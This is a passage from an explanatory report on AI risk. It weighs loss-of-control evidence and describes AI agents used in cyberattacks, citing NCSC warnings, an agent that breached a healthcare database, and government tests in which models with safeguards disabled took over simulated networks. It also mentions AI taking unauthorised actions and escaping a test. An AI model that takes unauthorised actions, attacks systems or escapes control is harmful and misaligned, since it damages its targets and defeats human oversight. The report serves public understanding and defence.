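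None of this evidence gives a probability of extinction. Even a precise estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not give one, because a catastrophe can fall far short of killing everyone. The evidence does undermine the view that loss of control is pure science fiction, because the early steps in such a scenario, a capable model and an action nobody authorised, have both occurred.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

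Cyberattacks are hard to classify in the argument over present and future harms. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combine software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software lets a model search a target's systems for weaknesses and try each in turn.

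An analyst from the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attacker who asked the model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina but did not explain how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports their view that the tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. These differences are enough to change who gets attacked. Skilled criminals may never have thought a small clinic worth a week of their time, but they may well attack it if a machine can do the work in 90 minutes.

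The officials gave no count, so it is hard to tell how large the rise is. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, since attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand, or reports of incidents may arrive late.

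The models' abilities are growing quickly. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder tests. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat this. But CrowdStrike's analyst said that attackers already get good results from older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If open models reach the level of today's best, attackers will be able to do the same with those.

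Defence can still work against better models. The NCSC's officials said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen, and that current tools are noisy enough on a network for defenders to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. Fixing known weaknesses protects a hospital against criminals who use agents, and to some extent against an agent that has escaped from a test, so this kind of spending, at least, addresses both present harms and future risks.
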